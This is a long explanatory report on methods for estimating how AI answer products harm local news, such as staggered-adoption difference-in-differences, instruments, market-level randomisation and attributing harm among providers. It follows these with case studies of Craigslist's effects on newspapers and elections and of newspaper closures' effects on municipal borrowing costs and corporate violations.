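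*Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) shows that the older estimator can be interpreted causally only if effects stay constant over time and trends are parallel. Slow structural harms are unlikely to meet the first condition because their effects build up over years.

Newer estimators compare each town only with towns that do not yet have the product. In the table, only one such comparison is possible, in year 1, because every town has the product by year 2. If the table also included towns that never got the product and stayed at 100, the newer estimators would recover all three losses (10, 30 and 10), which average about 17. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) is a practitioner's guide to these methods.

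In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) used AI agents to rerun 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers and check how often the older method had misled people in practice. Switching to a newer method changed the sign of the effect in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons, depending on the method, but some of those reversals were noise. Hull puts the probability that the older method gave a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at only 0.7% to 2.4%. The newer methods were also less precise, with standard errors 9% to 40% larger on average.

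Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, ran the same test on two business journals and found reversals in 18.0% to 25.1% of comparisons. The results come from only about 30 papers, and a single paper could change some of them. But business researchers often study platforms entering markets or adding features, which is more like the release of an AI product than much of what economists study. An older estimate of a platform's effect is worth rerunning before anyone relies on it, but the method's age alone is not enough reason to reject the estimate.

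### Instruments, synthetic controls and plain before-and-after

People usually choose whether to use a product, and those who do may differ from those who don't. An instrumental variable addresses this problem by using an outside influence on use. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied an AI tool for writing cover letters on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs. Only workers on certain membership plans had access, so Cui and colleagues used the change in access as an instrument for use.

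The estimated effect of using the tool is the effect of access on quality divided by the effect of access on use. Suppose access raises the share of letters written with the tool by 20 percentage points and the average quality score by 2 points. If access affects quality only through use, then using the tool raises quality by 2 ÷ 0.20, or 10 points. The estimate depends mostly on that condition, which data can rarely prove. If the members with access also received free writing lessons that month, the estimate would wrongly include the effect of the lessons.

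Economists have similarly used Craigslist's arrival as an instrument for newspaper closures. This instrument would be suspect if it also predicted worse government in towns that had no newspaper. An instrument that barely affects the suspected cause is also unreliable, because the method divides by the size of that effect, and dividing by a number close to zero turns small errors into large ones.

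A synthetic control is useful when a product launches in one country and no other country resembles it closely. The researcher builds a blend, say 60% Austria and 40% Denmark, whose past newspaper traffic tracks that of the launch country, and uses the blend's later traffic to estimate what would have happened without the launch. This assumes that the match would have continued and that neither Austria nor Denmark had a shock of its own. A poor match before the launch casts doubt on the result, as does finding a similar gap between a country where nothing launched and its own blend. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) combines this approach with difference-in-differences to study activity on the code-sharing site GitHub.

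The weakest design compares the same place before and after AI is deployed and assumes that nothing else changed. Much of the public evidence from publishers takes this form. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for a 70% drop in its advertising revenue, and that the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. Losses that large deserve investigation, but these reports are a skewed sample because unharmed sites have no reason to announce that they are unharmed.

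The Wikipedia data show how misleading such a comparison can be. Average search visits to English articles fell by about 16% between the months before the American launch and the months after. Visits to German versions of the same articles fell by about 11%, although AI Overviews were not a default in Germany. Attributing the whole English decline to AI Overviews would have overstated their estimated effect about threefold.

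News sites had another complication, which Zhao and Berman (2025) point out in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*: Google also changed its core ranking algorithm in August 2024. Both search referrals and direct visits fell after the two changes. Direct visitors do not come through a results page, so the drop in direct visits suggests that something else was also happening, unless people who no longer found a site through search also stopped going to it directly.

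### A launch everywhere at once

Comparisons between places require a place without the product. OpenAI released ChatGPT to most of the world on the same day in November 2022, so there was no group of countries still waiting for it to use as a comparison.

One way researchers have tried to rebuild a comparison group is to compare websites that a chatbot can easily replace to websites that it can't. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compares the programming site Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and with mathematics sites. A researcher could similarly compare newspapers that depend heavily on search with those whose readers come through a newsletter. But this method measures only the difference between AI's effects on the two groups. If AI reduces visits by 20 in the first group and 10 in the second, the comparison will show a loss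 of 10, and the 10 that both groups lost will look like part of the general decline.

Another way is to study a place that lost access. Italy's government banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and the service returned four weeks later. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed the daily output of more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries around the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) used France and Portugal as the comparison group and checked that activity there had moved in parallel with Italy's. Because the ban was a surprise, it is a good experiment in how programmers cope without a tool they have started to use. It provides very little evidence about newspapers, because editors would not rehire reporters based on four weeks of traffic.

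A ban may not keep people from using a product, either. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a classifier to recognise words that early ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and applied it to scientific preprints. They found more use in countries where OpenAI prohibited access than in countries where it was legal, mostly because of China. The classifier infers use from style, and scientists are better than most people at getting round a block. Still, a study of scientists that used China as the "no ChatGPT" group would be comparing two groups that both use ChatGPT. If it had the same effect in both groups, the estimate would be close to zero however large that effect was.

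### From individual users to whole markets

Experiments are the strongest design, but they can miss structural harms. An experiment that hides AI summaries from a few hundred people can measure how those people's clicks change, but not how publishers respond when everyone sees summaries. A few hundred people are too few for any publisher to notice, or to reorganise a newsroom for.

Publishers do respond when the whole market changes. About 75% of the top publishers in Zhao and Berman's data blocked AI companies' crawlers at some point from mid-2023, apparently to protect their content. Within six weeks, their weekly visits fell by about 7% compared with publishers that had not blocked. Publishers also added more interactive material to their pages and advertised a larger share of editorial jobs. These responses mostly came before AI Overviews. Publishers also chose when to block, so the 7%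 is less certain than an experimental result. But the findings show that publishers may respond to lost clicks in ways other than cutting reporters, and that blocking crawlers can reduce a publisher's readership.

*Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) describes the same problem in economics, using the example of a tuition subsidy. In a small trial, the subsidy leads more students to enrol, because a degree costs them less and still raises their pay by as much as before. If every student receives the subsidy, the number of graduates rises and the extra pay for having a degree falls, which makes enrolling less worthwhile. Ignoring this feedback can make the estimated effect wrong by a factor of ten.

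The Freelancer.com study covers both individual workers and the whole market. For individual workers, access to the AI tool made cover letters fit the job advertisement better and may have brought a few more replies from employers, although that finding was not robust. Across the market, the correlation between a letter's fit and a reply fell by about half, and employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores. A trial on a few workers would have shown that letters improved, but not that employers had come to rely on them less. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, though their data end five months after the launch. The market-wide evidence is also weaker than the evidence on individual access because it comes from a before-and-after comparison.

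The remedy is to randomise whole markets. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues did this with a job-counselling programme for young French graduates (*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, 2012). They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets to offer counselling to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers, then randomly chose who got it within each market.

A hypothetical town with 100 job seekers and 30 vacancies shows why both draws matter. Half of the job seekers get counselling, and 18 of them find work, compared with 12 of the others. Comparing individuals gives an apparent gain of 12 percentage points (36% against 24%). But employers have filled the same 30 vacancies they would have filled without counselling. Only a comparison with an uncounselled town, where 30% find work, shows that the programme harmed the people it left out. Crépon and colleagues found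 something similar in France. The counselled graduates were more likely to have a stable job after eight months, but partly at the expense of others, and the programme had very little net benefit. J-PAL's summary of the study, *job placement and displacement* (2013), notes that displacement was greatest where competition for jobs was strongest.

Most studies of AI cover only individuals or firms. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on a large shopping platform and acknowledges that they leave out competitors' responses on prices and advertising. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns against generalising from trials of workers' productivity to the labour market. Generalising from individuals or firms to a whole market can overstate or understate the harm. Publishers, for example, might adapt and lose less than the clicks suggest,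 or they might be able to absorb a loss from a few readers but have to close newsrooms when it comes from all their readers.

### Dividing an effect among providers

People can now get AI answers from search engines and several chatbots, so a study of one product can easily pick up the effects of another. OpenAI released GPT-4 about a month before the cover-letter tool appeared, and Cui and colleagues had to assume that GPT-4's effect on letters had settled by then. Bao and colleagues identify a "clean period" in which ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot of its kind. It lasted less than ten weeks, from 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023.

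Even a perfect measurement of AI's total effect would not show how much to attribute to each company. The simplest rule is to divide the harm by market share, so a provider that gives 60% of the answers is assigned 60% of the harm. Regulators could calculate this from usage figures, but it is not obvious which market to use. For example, a coding assistant may have millions of users without reducing visits to newspaper websites.

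The alternative is marginal contribution, which is how much less harm there would be if one provider had stayed out. This is closer to what most people mean by causing something, but it can give strange totals. Suppose provider A diverts 60 visits from a newspaper and provider B diverts 40, and the newspaper cuts its only reporter once its losses reach some threshold. The middle columns show how many reporter jobs are saved if that provider alone withdraws and its users go back to the newspaper.

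| Losses at which the paper cuts the post | Posts saved if A withdraws | Posts saved if B withdraws | Average over both orders of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | Half each |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | All to A |
| 70 | 1 | 1 | Half each |

When the threshold is 30, either provider alone is enough to eliminate the post, so each can correctly say that withdrawing would not have saved it. When the threshold is 70, both are necessary, so each provider's marginal contribution is one post, and the contributions add up to two although the paper lost only one. Market share gives 60% and 40% in every row, regardless of the threshold.

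The last column shows each provider's Shapley value, a compromise from game theory. This is the harm a provider adds when the providers arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival. The shares always add up to the actual harm. But calculating them requires knowing what would happen with every combination of providers, which gets difficult with more than a few.

The effect of withdrawing one product also depends on how many of its users switch to another. If A withdrew and half of its 60 diverted visits became visits to B's product, B would divert 70, and the newspaper would cut the post in all three rows. A regulator deciding whether to restrict one company needs this marginal figure, including switching. Market share is a more workable basis for a levy on the whole industry, because the levy doesn't rest on a claim that one firm's withdrawal would have saved the reporter's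 job. Researchers could learn something about switching from a long outage at one provider by counting how many of its users go to a rival and how many go to the original websites.

### Proving the whole chain

Suppose good studies show that AI answers reduce visits to newspaper websites, that lost visits reduce staff, and that smaller staffs lead to worse local government. Multiplying these effects together can still give a wrong estimate of AI's effect on local government, because the studies may describe different newspapers.

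In a hypothetical group of ten newspapers, AI halves visits to the five city papers, which have enough savings to keep all their reporters. AI does not reduce visits to the five rural papers, because their readers use newsletters, but each rural paper would lose one reporter if its visits halved. One study correctly finds that AI halves visits at half the papers. Another, using an earlier shock that hit all ten, correctly finds that halving visits makes half the papers lose a reporter. Multiplying these two shares across the ten papers suggests that they have lost two or three reporters because of AI, when they have lost none.

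The source of a loss can matter too. A newspaper that lost its classified advertising to Craigslist did not necessarily lose readers, whereas the first thing it loses to AI answers is readers. An editor might cut different things in each case, so the effect of Craigslist on staffing may not predict the effect of AI answers.

Stronger evidence would come from using a single source of variation to study every step in the chain. If a search engine launched AI answers in some towns two years before others, researchers could compare visits, revenue, staff and council contracts between the two sets of towns. A difference in contracts would show that AI answers affected them, even if nobody knew how. Differences in visits, revenue and staff would make the proposed path more believable.

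*The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (2025) sets similar conditions for its own conclusion. It compares firms in Hong Kong, where LinkedIn stopped using members' data to train its AI, with firms in Singapore. To attribute worse hiring to that change, the study needs to show that many firms recruit through LinkedIn, that the data plausibly improved LinkedIn's matching, that the firms most reliant on outside platforms suffered most, and that nothing else in Hong Kong explains the result.

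Even an end-to-end comparison could not separate the effect of lost traffic from that of owners' decisions to replace reporters with AI, since both would show up in the launch towns. Isolating the effect of lost traffic would require an experiment, such as compensating a random half of the affected papers for the revenue they lost with those visits. Lost revenue would be responsible if the compensated papers kept their reporters and the others did not, but not if both groups cut the same number of reporting jobs.

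### Planning a release so that others can measure it

A developer could make much of this easier before launch by randomizing the order in which regions within one country get the product. Google's country-by-country release of AI Overviews accidentally gave researchers a comparison group, but a worse one than random ordering would have, because it had a different language and different news. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, show that with random adoption dates, even the standard difference-in-differences estimator is unbiased for a particular weighted average of the effects. That average may not be the one a regulator wants, so the newer estimators would still be useful.

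For harm to local news, the regions should match the areas that newspapers serve, so that a publisher's whole audience gets the product at about the same time. The developer could also vary the share of users with access across regions, from none to all, as the French counselling study did. Comparing regions at 25% and 75% would show whether the damage grows in proportion to use or jumps when a paper has to cut a job. The experiment would need many regions. Roth and colleagues note that standard methods can perform poorly when only a few groups receive the treatment.

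Some regions would have to wait much longer than a normal product test lasts, because staffing and local government respond slowly. Few companies will withhold a successful product from a region for three years, and users there could fairly complain about missing something useful. They could also go to a competitor, which would gradually turn the waiting regions into treated ones. Delaying release by a year in a few regions might be a practical compromise, and could capture effects on revenue and perhaps the first staff cuts. Studying later effects would require comparing regions by how long they had had the product, despite the weaknesses of that method.

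Keeping good records takes less effort. The developer could save at least a full year of referral figures from before the launch, broken down by region and publisher, and log each search where a summary appeared or would have appeared in a region still waiting for the launch. Those records would give researchers a baseline and a set of placebo searches. The developer should also record changes to its ranking algorithm and avoid making a large one in the same month as a launch. Keeping the regional dates quiet until launch would stop publishers from reacting early, though they may reasonably want the warning.

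Outsiders need these figures in a usable form. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, publishes how many visits each article gets from search engines each month, but withholds counts below 10 from any one source. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that withholding these counts made almost no difference to their estimates for popular articles. If the same rule were applied to individual stories on a small weekly newspaper's website, it might hide most of the site's traffic, so a developer would do better to publish totals for each newspaper.

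## How Craigslist weakened local newspapers and changed elections

Craigslist, a website for mostly free classified advertisements, gave economists a rare chance to trace the effects of lost advertising from newspapers through to elections, using a single source of variation. The site opened in American cities on different dates and took classified advertising, which some newspapers depended on far more than others. Researchers could therefore compare prices, staff, coverage and readership across newspapers, and voting across the counties they served.

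### From an email list to 331 local sites

In 2000, US newspapers earned $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from circulation. Classified ads brought in 40% of the advertising money, according to *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021). Ads for things like cars, flats and jobs thus provided about a third of the industry's income from these two sources.

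Craig Newmark started Craigslist in 1995 as an email list for friends in the San Francisco Bay Area. As Nieman Lab recounts, he moved it to the web in 1996, and in 2000 the company still had a staff of nine. It then expanded elsewhere, starting with big cities such as Boston, New York and Chicago, and reached 115 locations in 2005 and 331 in 2008. Most ads were free, though a job ad in the Bay Area cost $75, compared with about $700 in a newspaper.

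An early estimate of the revenue newspapers lost to Craigslist didn't account for what advertisers would have done without it. A 2004 research report put the loss for Bay Area papers at $50 million to $65 million a year. Techdirt's *Is Craigslist Costing Bay Area Newspapers $65 Million Per Year?* (2004) objected that the report seemed to assume every Craigslist job ad would otherwise have run in a newspaper at nearly ten times the price. Without Craigslist, a café that paid $75 to advertise for a dishwasher might have put a card in its window instead. If only one advertiser in three would have paid the newspaper's price, the loss was a third of the estimate.

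### Five billion dollars changes hands

Seamans and Zhu (2014), in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, had a better method. They used the fact that Craigslist arrived in different places at different times, and compared newspapers that relied heavily on classified ads with those that did not. They counted a newspaper as reliant if it had a manager for classified ads.

In *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*, Seamans reports estimates that newspapers that relied on classified ads saw their classified rates fall by 20.7% and their circulation by 4.4%, while their subscription prices rose by 3.3%. Their rates for display ads, the larger ads that shops and brands buy, fell by 3.1%, although Craigslist did not sell them. The losses could spread because a newspaper sells news to readers and access to those readers to advertisers. When each reader brings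 in less classified revenue, the paper has less reason to keep subscriptions cheap. Some readers then leave, and shops pay less to reach those who remain.

Seamans and Zhu estimated that buyers of classified ads saved $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. Forbes, in a passage reproduced in NYU Stern's *Prof. Robert Seamans's research on Craigslist's impact on newspapers* (2013), described the same $5 billion as lost newspaper revenue. Both descriptions are fair, because advertisers gained what publishers lost. The $5 billion is therefore a pecuniary externality and doesn't measure any loss to the public.

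The $5 billion is also small beside the industry's decline. Over eight years it averages about $0.6 billion a year, whereas newspapers' annual advertising revenue fell by $23 billion between 2000 and 2010. Craigslist probably cost them more in the later years, but most of the fall must have had other causes. Columbia Journalism Review notes that Craigslist expanded nationally in the year the dot-com bubble burst, which ended a boom in job advertising. Peter Zollman, a consultant who has followed the classified business for 25 years, called it a "gross canard" that Craigslist killed newspapers. His 2019 analysis, quoted in Slashdot's *Did Craigslist Really Kill the Newspaper Industry?* (2025), noted that several well-managed Scandinavian papers found ways to prosper.

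### Fewer editors, as many newspapers

Djourelova and colleagues studied effects beyond prices. They digitised the yearbooks in which the trade publisher Editor & Publisher listed the staff of more than 1,500 daily newspapers from 1995 to 2010. Using difference-in-differences, they compared papers before and after Craigslist reached their home county, at dates ranging from 1995 to 2009. About 45% of the papers had no local Craigslist in those years and served as a control group. Like Seamans and Zhu, they also compared papers that had a classified-ads manager in 2000 with papers that had none. Craigslist carried neither news nor display ads, so its arrival directly affected only classified revenue.

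After Craigslist arrived, newspapers cut an average of 1.2 jobs, or about 6%. Reliant papers account for this loss, having cut about 2.7 jobs each. Papers without a classified manager gained 0.3 of a job, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 2021 draft reports a figure of 14% for reliant papers, which is the 3.0-job gap between the two groups divided by the average of 21.4 jobs. The reliant papers' own loss was nearer 13%.

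The table gives the draft's main results in the same form. The results for elections and newspaper numbers compare counties whose papers relied more on classified ads with counties whose papers relied less on them.

| Outcome | Sample average | Extra change where papers relied on classified ads |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs listed per paper | 21.4 | −3.0 |
| Editors covering politics | 0.63 | −0.15 |
| Editors covering sport | 1.01 | No significant change |
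| Newspapers in the county | – | No significant change |
| Copies sold per resident | 0.19 | −0.008 |
| Gap between Republican vote shares for president and for Congress | 11 points | −1.4 points |
| Chance of an ideologically extreme House candidate in the general election | 74% | +7 points |

Neither the number of newspapers nor the average number of pages per issue changed significantly, so anyone monitoring local news by those measures would have concluded that Craigslist had done no damage. The Local News Initiative's count of counties without local news has the same limitation today. The yearbooks would have been a better monitor because they came out annually and gave job titles, and the estimated job losses grew over the four years after Craigslist's arrival. Some weakened papers may have closed after 2010, when the data end.

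The cuts fell most heavily on editors covering politics, whose average number dropped by 0.15 from 0.63, or almost a quarter. Djourelova and colleagues suggest that newspapers cut where good coverage costs most. A political reporter needs years to learn the subject and cultivate sources. For much of the 20th century, local papers with little competition made large advertising profits, and their journalists could spend part of the money on work they valued more than readers or advertisers did. In *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts, 2025), Martin said he had not expected the effects to be so concentrated in political reporting.

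The job counts are rough. The researchers identified political editors by words in their titles, including "city" and "local", so the group probably includes people who ran general local news. The yearbooks also seem to list mostly managers and editors, so the study may have missed many cuts among reporters.

### Less politics, and fewer readers

To measure coverage, Djourelova and colleagues searched the archives of over 800 newspapers for the names of members of Congress and congressional candidates from each paper's state. After Craigslist arrived, mentions of these politicians fell by about 30% at papers that relied heavily on classified ads, relative to other papers. Mentions of national party leaders did not fall. In their 2021 draft, the researchers suggested that papers could take national stories from news agencies, but only their own staff would write about the local congresswoman.

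The final version (Djourelova, Durante and Martin 2025, *Review of Economic Studies*) has a different result for national politicians. Butts reports that mentions of local congressional candidates fell by 12% on average, and that mentions of local, state and national politicians fell by similar amounts. The 12% is an average effect, while the 30% was a gap between reliant papers and the rest, so the lower number does not necessarily mean the effect was weaker. But if coverage of national politicians also fell, the explanation about news agencies no longer fits.

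Djourelova and colleagues had already reported similar evidence in the draft, where they used a statistical model to sort the opening paragraphs of two million articles by topic. At papers that relied more on classified ads, coverage of Congress, the federal government and foreign affairs declined, while coverage of sport and crime did not. Only obituaries showed any sign of growth.

The topic most relevant to town councils, built around words such as "council", "mayor" and "board", fell in weight by 0.014 from an average of 0.31. That is a drop of less than 5%, and the estimate is significant only by a lenient standard. The study therefore provides much better evidence that newspapers reduced their coverage of Congress than that they reduced their coverage of local government.

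Circulation per resident fell by about 4% at reliant papers relative to others, close to what Seamans and Zhu had found. Survey evidence suggests that people stopped reading because the news got worse, rather than because they could now find classified ads on Craigslist. Djourelova and colleagues started with surveys from 1999 to 2001, in which 34% of respondents often read the classified section and 63% the general news. They then used traits such as age and education to predict which people in later surveys would have read each section. The decline came from people with the profile of news readers, and readership fell no more among likely readers of classified ads than among anyone else.

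Higher subscription prices could also have driven readers away, but the two studies disagree about whether prices rose. Djourelova and colleagues found no significant increase. Their result is probably more reliable than Seamans and Zhu's because they had data on more newspapers and years, and they measured each newspaper's reliance on classified ads before Craigslist arrived, so its response to Craigslist could not affect which group it was in. A small price rise may still have contributed to the loss of readers.

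For the public, it matters more whether the lost readers got their news elsewhere. Surveys and web-browsing records showed no significant increase in the use of national newspapers, television, radio or online news. The 2021 abstract concluded that other sources had not made up for the decline, but the data cannot rule out a modest amount of switching. The 2025 abstract omits that conclusion and adds that readership fell most among people with a high interest in politics.

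### How people voted

If a county gives the Republican candidate for president 55% of its vote and the Republican candidate for the House 44%, some people probably split their ticket, voting for different parties on the same day. The average gap in the data was also 11 points. After Craigslist arrived, the gap narrowed by about 1.4 points, or 13%, in counties whose papers relied heavily on classified ads, relative to other counties. Djourelova and colleagues think that voters who know little about a local candidate vote by party instead.

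They also found that more ideologically extreme candidates reached House general elections and that their share of the vote rose by 5.6 points. Martin's explanation is that voters in party primaries could no longer tell moderates from extremists. This fits the finding in the final version that political coverage fell most before primaries.

The researchers placed candidates on a left–right scale according to their campaign donors and used "extreme" broadly, for anyone outside the middle half of House candidates in 2000. By that definition, 74% of the races in the data already had an extreme candidate. The finding is therefore that politics shifted away from the centre, which need not have involved fringe politicians winning seats.

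The draft's introduction reports no significant effect on turnout, but the detailed results show some evidence that turnout fell in presidential elections, and a smaller, non-significant fall in House elections. Djourelova and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive but not conclusive". They note that the people who gave up their newspaper tended to be older, richer and better educated, and such people usually vote anyway. Hayes and Lawless (2018), in *The Decline of Local News and Its Effects*, followed the same people from 2010 to 2014 and found that their engagement fell as local coverage of House campaigns shrank. But engagement is a broader measure than turnout, and people who lose interest in a campaign may still vote out of habit.

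### Was it really Craigslist?

Craigslist tended to reach large, well-connected places first. A county one standard deviation higher on the study's population measure got the site about 15 months earlier, and a county one standard deviation higher in the number of internet providers got it about 16 months earlier. Such places might have lost newspaper jobs in those years even without Craigslist, so Djourelova and colleagues adjusted for both factors. After that adjustment, a local paper's circulation, staff size and use of a classified manager did not predict when Craigslist would arrive.

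Newmark's attitude to money makes it even less likely that Craigslist deliberately targeted places with weak newspapers. A company focused on profit might have entered those places first, but Craigslist had so little interest in profit that eBay, a minority shareholder, took Newmark to court over it.

Staff numbers also did not diverge significantly in the years before Craigslist arrived, although that check is not conclusive. Djourelova and colleagues ran it with one of the newer estimators, but their main estimates of 6% and 14% come from the older two-way regression, which can understate damage that grows over time.

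The dot-com crash is a harder alternative explanation to rule out. It sharply reduced job advertising just as Craigslist was moving into big cities, and papers that relied on job ads would have suffered most. The estimates hold when the researchers compare only papers in the same media market, which should have had similar local economies. But a crash concentrated in city centres could still have affected a city paper more than a nearby suburban one.

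The 14% figure for reliant papers has another weakness. Suppose a national job-search site took ads from every newspaper that relied on them, whether or not the paper's county had Craigslist. The main equation in the 2021 draft gives all papers the same national trend, after adjusting for the type of county, so some of the damage from the job-search site could show up as an effect of Craigslist. The average loss of 6% is less exposed to this problem. Djourelova and colleagues released their data and code in a *Replication package* (2023), so other researchers could add a separate trend for reliant papers to the draft's equation and see how much of the 14% remains.

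Whether a newspaper had a classified manager is a reasonable but rough measure of how much it relied on classified ads. In a sample of 262 newspapers, those with such a manager gave about 35% more pages to classified ads than papers of similar circulation and length without one. But the measure groups a paper that earned half its income from classifieds with one that earned a quarter. Misplacing papers in this way would usually make the two groups look more alike than they are.

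Newspapers with classified managers were also larger, and large newspapers might have declined for other reasons. But the result did not change when the researchers allowed Craigslist's effect to vary with circulation, and it was somewhat stronger among smaller newspapers. Also, only a newspaper that has a classified manager can dismiss one, but this cannot explain much of the gap of 3.0 jobs, because all advertising managers together account for less than half a job. News executives and editors account for about one job.

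The evidence is weaker for the effect on voting. A congressional district can contain many counties and newspapers, so staffing at one paper is only loosely connected to any one election. Most of the estimates are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but some only at 10%. American politics was also polarising over these years for many other reasons. One of those could explain the result only if it grew faster after Craigslist arrived, and mainly where newspapers relied on classified ads, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

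Research on the arrival of television makes the finding more believable. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) summarises work by Angelucci and colleagues, who found that television reduced newspapers' readers and advertising, and that the papers then cut local news. Votes for Congress became more closely aligned with votes for president, much as they did after Craigslist.

Rubado and Jennings (2020), in *Political Consequences of the Endangered Local Watchdog*, studied local government more directly by comparing staffing at 11 California newspapers with 20 years of mayoral elections. After larger staff cuts, fewer candidates ran for mayor, winners had bigger margins and more incumbents ran unopposed. With only 11 papers and no outside shock like Craigslist's arrival, they could not rule out that a city's decline caused both the staff cuts and the loss of political competition.

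Even if Craigslist changed how people voted, the change is not necessarily a harm. Someone who votes for the same party in every race may know exactly what they want, and some voters prefer candidates far from the centre. The case for harm is that people voted with less information than they would otherwise have had. The fall in political coverage is direct evidence of this in a way that changes in voting alone are not.

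### What free ads were worth

The benefits of Craigslist went beyond the $5 billion that advertisers saved. Someone who would never have paid a newspaper to advertise an old sofa could now list it for free. Kroft and Pope (2014), in *Does Online Search Crowd Out Traditional Search and Improve Matching Efficiency?*, found that Craigslist reduced rental vacancies, which suggests that landlords and tenants found each other more quickly. They found no effect on unemployment, even though job ads moved out of newspapers.

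Nobody has estimated the dollar value of the lost political coverage, but the cost of replacing the staff can be roughly estimated. Craigslist entered the home counties of about 850 of the newspapers. At 1.2 jobs each, they lost roughly 1,000 jobs. If each job cost $75,000 a year, replacing them all would have cost about $75 million a year, or an eighth of what advertisers were saving. The cost would be higher if the yearbooks left out many reporters, but even three times that amount would be less than half of the advertisers' savings.

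On these numbers, blocking Craigslist to protect local journalism would have done more harm than good, but funding the journalism some other way would have been worth the money. The market didn't provide that funding, because a landlord who saved $50 on an ad had no reason to give any of it to the local paper.

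## What happened to local government and business when newspapers closed

The Craigslist research measured staffing, coverage and votes, but not whether officials wasted more money once fewer journalists were watching. The best evidence on waste comes from places where a newspaper closed. A closure happens on a known date and ends a whole newsroom's coverage, so its effects should be easier to detect than those of losing one or two jobs.

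### What lenders charge

American towns and counties borrow by selling municipal bonds. Lenders want a higher interest rate if they expect officials to waste money, or if they know less about what officials are doing. In *Financing dies in darkness?*, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) tested whether rates rose after a county lost a daily newspaper. They followed 1,596 dailies from 1996 to 2015 and found 204 closures in counties with three or fewer dailies. They then compared bonds from these counties with bonds from other counties in the same state and year.

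Gao and colleagues used "closure" broadly. Of the 296 newspapers that dropped out of their data, only 68 had shut down or been absorbed by another newspaper, while 152 had cut back to fewer than four days a week. They say that excluding the newspapers that only cut back does not significantly change their results.

After a closure, rates on new bonds rose by an average of 5.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The rise was 10.6 basis points for revenue bonds, which a town repays from the income of a particular project, such as a hospital. A rise of ten basis points adds $65,000 a year to the cost of an average $65 million bond issue, or $650,000 over ten years. For general obligation bonds, which are safer because local taxes back them, the rise was 2.1 basis points and not statistically significant.

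The effect took about three years to reach its full size. Gao and colleagues found that revenue bond rates were about 6 basis points higher than before when they counted from one year after the closure, and 9.5 basis points higher when they counted from three years after. Starting later than that made little difference. Coverage had begun to shrink before the closures. The papers that closed had been publishing about 150 articles a year on local government budgets, but published 130 in the year before closure and 80 in the year they closed.

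A failing local economy could both close a newspaper and worry lenders. To account for this, Gao and colleagues matched each county with a neighbour of similar population that still had its own paper. Bond rates rose by 7.3 basis points more in the county with the closure, and did not rise significantly in the neighbour. They also did not rise when a county with four or more papers lost one. Before 2008, closures had no significant effect on rates for insured bonds, whose insurers would pay if the town could not. After the financial crisis ruined or weakened most insurers, closures raised rates on those bonds too.

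These checks make a regional slump an unlikely explanation, but one county might still have had problems that its neighbour did not. Gao and colleagues therefore used Craigslist's arrival as an instrument for newspaper closures. In counties within 30 miles of a place that Craigslist entered, the probability of a closure rose by about ten percentage points and borrowing costs rose by 4.2 basis points. With a 90-mile radius, borrowing costs rose by 6.1 basis points.

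Those figures are close to the main result but not comparable with it, because they are averages over all the counties near a Craigslist site, and only about one in ten of those lost a paper because of it. If closures caused the whole increase, each one must have raised rates by 44 to 61 basis points, at least four times the direct estimates. A likely reason for the gap is that Craigslist also weakened papers that stayed open. In that case, the instrument cannot isolate the effect of closures, although the results still suggest that lost advertising revenue led to higher borrowing costs.

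The evidence that officials behaved worse is less certain. Counties with closures had about four more government employees per 1,000 residents than other counties in the same years, and collected $85 more tax per person. But Gao and colleagues did not account for differences that existed before the closures, so these counties may always have had larger governments. The evidence on bond sales is better. After a closure, officials became about three percentage points more likely to negotiate a sale with an underwriter instead of inviting competing bids. Negotiated sales generally cost taxpayers more.

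### Company violations

Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, asked whether companies also behaved worse. They studied counties where one of 33 daily newspapers closed. They compared 1,357 factories, shops and other workplaces of listed companies in those counties with workplaces elsewhere. They report that violations of federal rules rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2% over the three years after a closure.

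Later accounts have misreported these figures. The 15.2% increase was in penalties of all kinds, but Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* (2026) gives it as the increase in environmental violations. More than half of the violations in the data concerned workplace safety. Heese and colleagues studied pollution separately and found that toxic releases rose by about 18% at the workplaces that report them.

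The correct percentages are also easy to misread. Most workplaces have no violations in a typical year, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined, so Heese and colleagues added one to every count and dollar total before taking logarithms. On this scale, going from no violations to one adds 0.69, while going from no penalty to a typical penalty of $15,000 adds 9.6.

If 1.5 more workplaces in every hundred received a $15,000 penalty each year after a closure, the average would rise by about 0.01 on the violations scale and 0.15 on the penalties scale, close to the reported 1.1% and 15.2%. The same few extra cases could therefore account for both figures, even if individual penalties didn't grow. Workplaces averaged about 16 violations per hundred a year, so 1.5 more would be an increase of nearly a tenth.

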